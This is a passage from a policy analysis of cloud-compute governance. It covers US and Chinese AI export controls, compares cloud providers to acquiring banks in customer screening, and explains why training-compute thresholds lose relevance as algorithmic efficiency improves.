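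China is considering its own controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes a draft of October 16 that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. The restrictions would apply to deploying a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to giving foreigners access to it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

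If China adopts the draft, a Chinese company that wants to run a restricted model in a Malaysian data center may need permission from Beijing for the model, while the data center's supplier needs a license from Washington for the chips. The company could avoid both requirements by serving foreign users from computers in China, if it has enough chips there.

The main measures had reached the following stages by early December 2026:

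| Measure | What providers or their suppliers would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, Jan. 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report some training | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty |
| AI Diffusion Rule, Jan. 2025 | Follow worldwide licensing rules for chips and some model weights | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly withdrawn in Nov. 2026 |
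| Remote Access Security Act | Obtain licenses for remote use, if BIS requires them | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate |
| BIS remote-access rule, Nov. 2026 | Obtain licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies above the limit | In force, open to comments until Jan. 19, 2027 |
| China's draft, Oct. 2026 | Obtain permission to deploy restricted models overseas | Draft, with registration required in the meantime |

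### How cloud providers resemble acquiring banks

Acquiring banks and cloud providers both have contracts with their customers, send or receive their money, and can close their accounts. Both can face penalties for serving the wrong customer. Visa could fine a bank, and a data center that ignores the new rule may be unable to buy more chips.

The November rule requires data centers to look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS had already imposed a similar requirement in its January 2026 policy, under which Chinese companies that buy chips must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, according to the Federal Register.

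A cloud provider can easily miss who owns a customer if it looks only at the name on the contract. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how TikTok's owner used chips in Norway. The British cloud company Nscale had a contract with Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Nscale's documents for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

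The chips were about six times the new limit. Spring also provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so Nscale would have had a strong reason to keep Spring as a customer. Banks had the same conflict of interest with high-risk merchants, which paid unusually high fees.

Intermediaries can hide the user too. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba. The building's owner might know only Speedmatrix, just as a bank might know only the payment company that ran a pharmacy's transactions.

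A customer can also split its orders. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centers, it has 3,500 chips, but none of the data centers exceeds the limit. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model or many small experiments. No single provider would see the total, so a government would need to combine the providers' records.

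Nvidia has begun to act somewhat like a card network. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. This quota is much cruder than a test purchase because it can exclude a lawful Chinese customer and still admit one that the US government wants to stop.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, shows how slow enforcement has been. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

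That month, 17 months after Nvidia's decision, Malaysia was still only advising its data centers not to serve Megaspeed and six other blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). By comparison, banks usually closed a pharmacy's account within 30 days of a complaint.

Part of the difference is that investigators could identify a pharmacy's bank with a test purchase, but they have no comparable way to find out which data center trained a model or who rents a particular group of chips.

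Banks also had their own reason to be careful, because they were liable for disputed payments. A cloud provider that has been paid loses nothing if a customer trains a dangerous model, so its caution depends almost entirely on what governments and chip suppliers demand.

### When the provider and the developer are the same company

The comparison with banks is weakest for the largest developers. A pharmacy could not process its own Visa payments, but Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Epoch AI presumes that Meta's AI teams also mostly use Meta's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning some of the compute they use, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026.

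If an AI developer is its own cloud provider, nobody outside the company checks its identity or has a commercial reason to question its work. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that a company cannot avoid them by supplying its own computing. But a company's reports on itself are much weaker evidence than a separate provider's, so a regulator would have to inspect its records or machines.

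A cloud provider can be too closely tied to an AI developer to police it, even when the two are separate companies. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a provider that suspended such a customer would lose a great deal of revenue. Google supplies Anthropic with compute while competing with it. If Google also had to verify Anthropic's training runs, it might learn a competitor's plans, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that Google would enforce the rules fairly. OpenAI has also become a supplier itself, and Synergy lists it among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers.

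Cloud providers therefore have the most control over access for medium-sized customers, which need more chips than they can buy but aren't important enough to bargain. Many Chinese companies that rent chips abroad are in this position, while most of the American companies with the most advanced models are not.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Cloud providers cannot examine every customer who rents a few chips, so any screening scheme needs a threshold. Several rules have based the threshold on the number of operations needed to train a model. A provider can estimate this number without knowing what the model does, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

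The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In symbols:

compute needed after t years = compute needed at the start ÷ 6^t

After two years, a model that originally needed 10^26 operations needs 1/36 as many, or about 2.8 × 10^24. To convert this into chips, assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second at best, runs at 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour:

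| Time since the rule | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | $3.9 million |

If a rule's threshold stays at 10^26 operations for two years, the rule no longer covers the kind of model it was written for. By then, a developer that stays just below the threshold can train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start.

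The same arithmetic applies to the November 2026 rule, even though that rule limits the number of chips rather than the size of a training run. A Chinese company with 750 rented H100s would need more than ten years to train a model using 10^26 operations. After two years of progress at this rate, it could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months without exceeding the limit.

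These results depend heavily on the sixfold estimate, which is an average. If the rate were threefold a year, compute needs would fall to 1/9 after two years instead of 1/36. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so a small developer may not benefit from all the progress made at leading companies.

There is evidence that a threshold of 10^26 training operations already misses important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. The threshold in Biden's executive order would not have covered these models if it still applied.

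Kaplan added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Records from cloud providers could correct such errors, since providers can measure how much compute their customers use.

A government could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover many more customers. Heim and colleagues could call their proposal narrow because it applied to workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the assumptions in the table, lowering the threshold enough to keep pace for two years would bring in anyone who spends $4 million, including many universities and ordinary businesses. Providers would have to check them all, and a smaller share would be of interest.

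Governments could instead test what a finished model can do, which is closer to what they care about. The developer or an outside evaluator would have to run these tests, because a cloud provider cannot run them without access to the model. Providers could still report each customer's total compute use over a year, including experiments and the running of AI agents, which a threshold for single training runs leaves out. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual models now need less of it.
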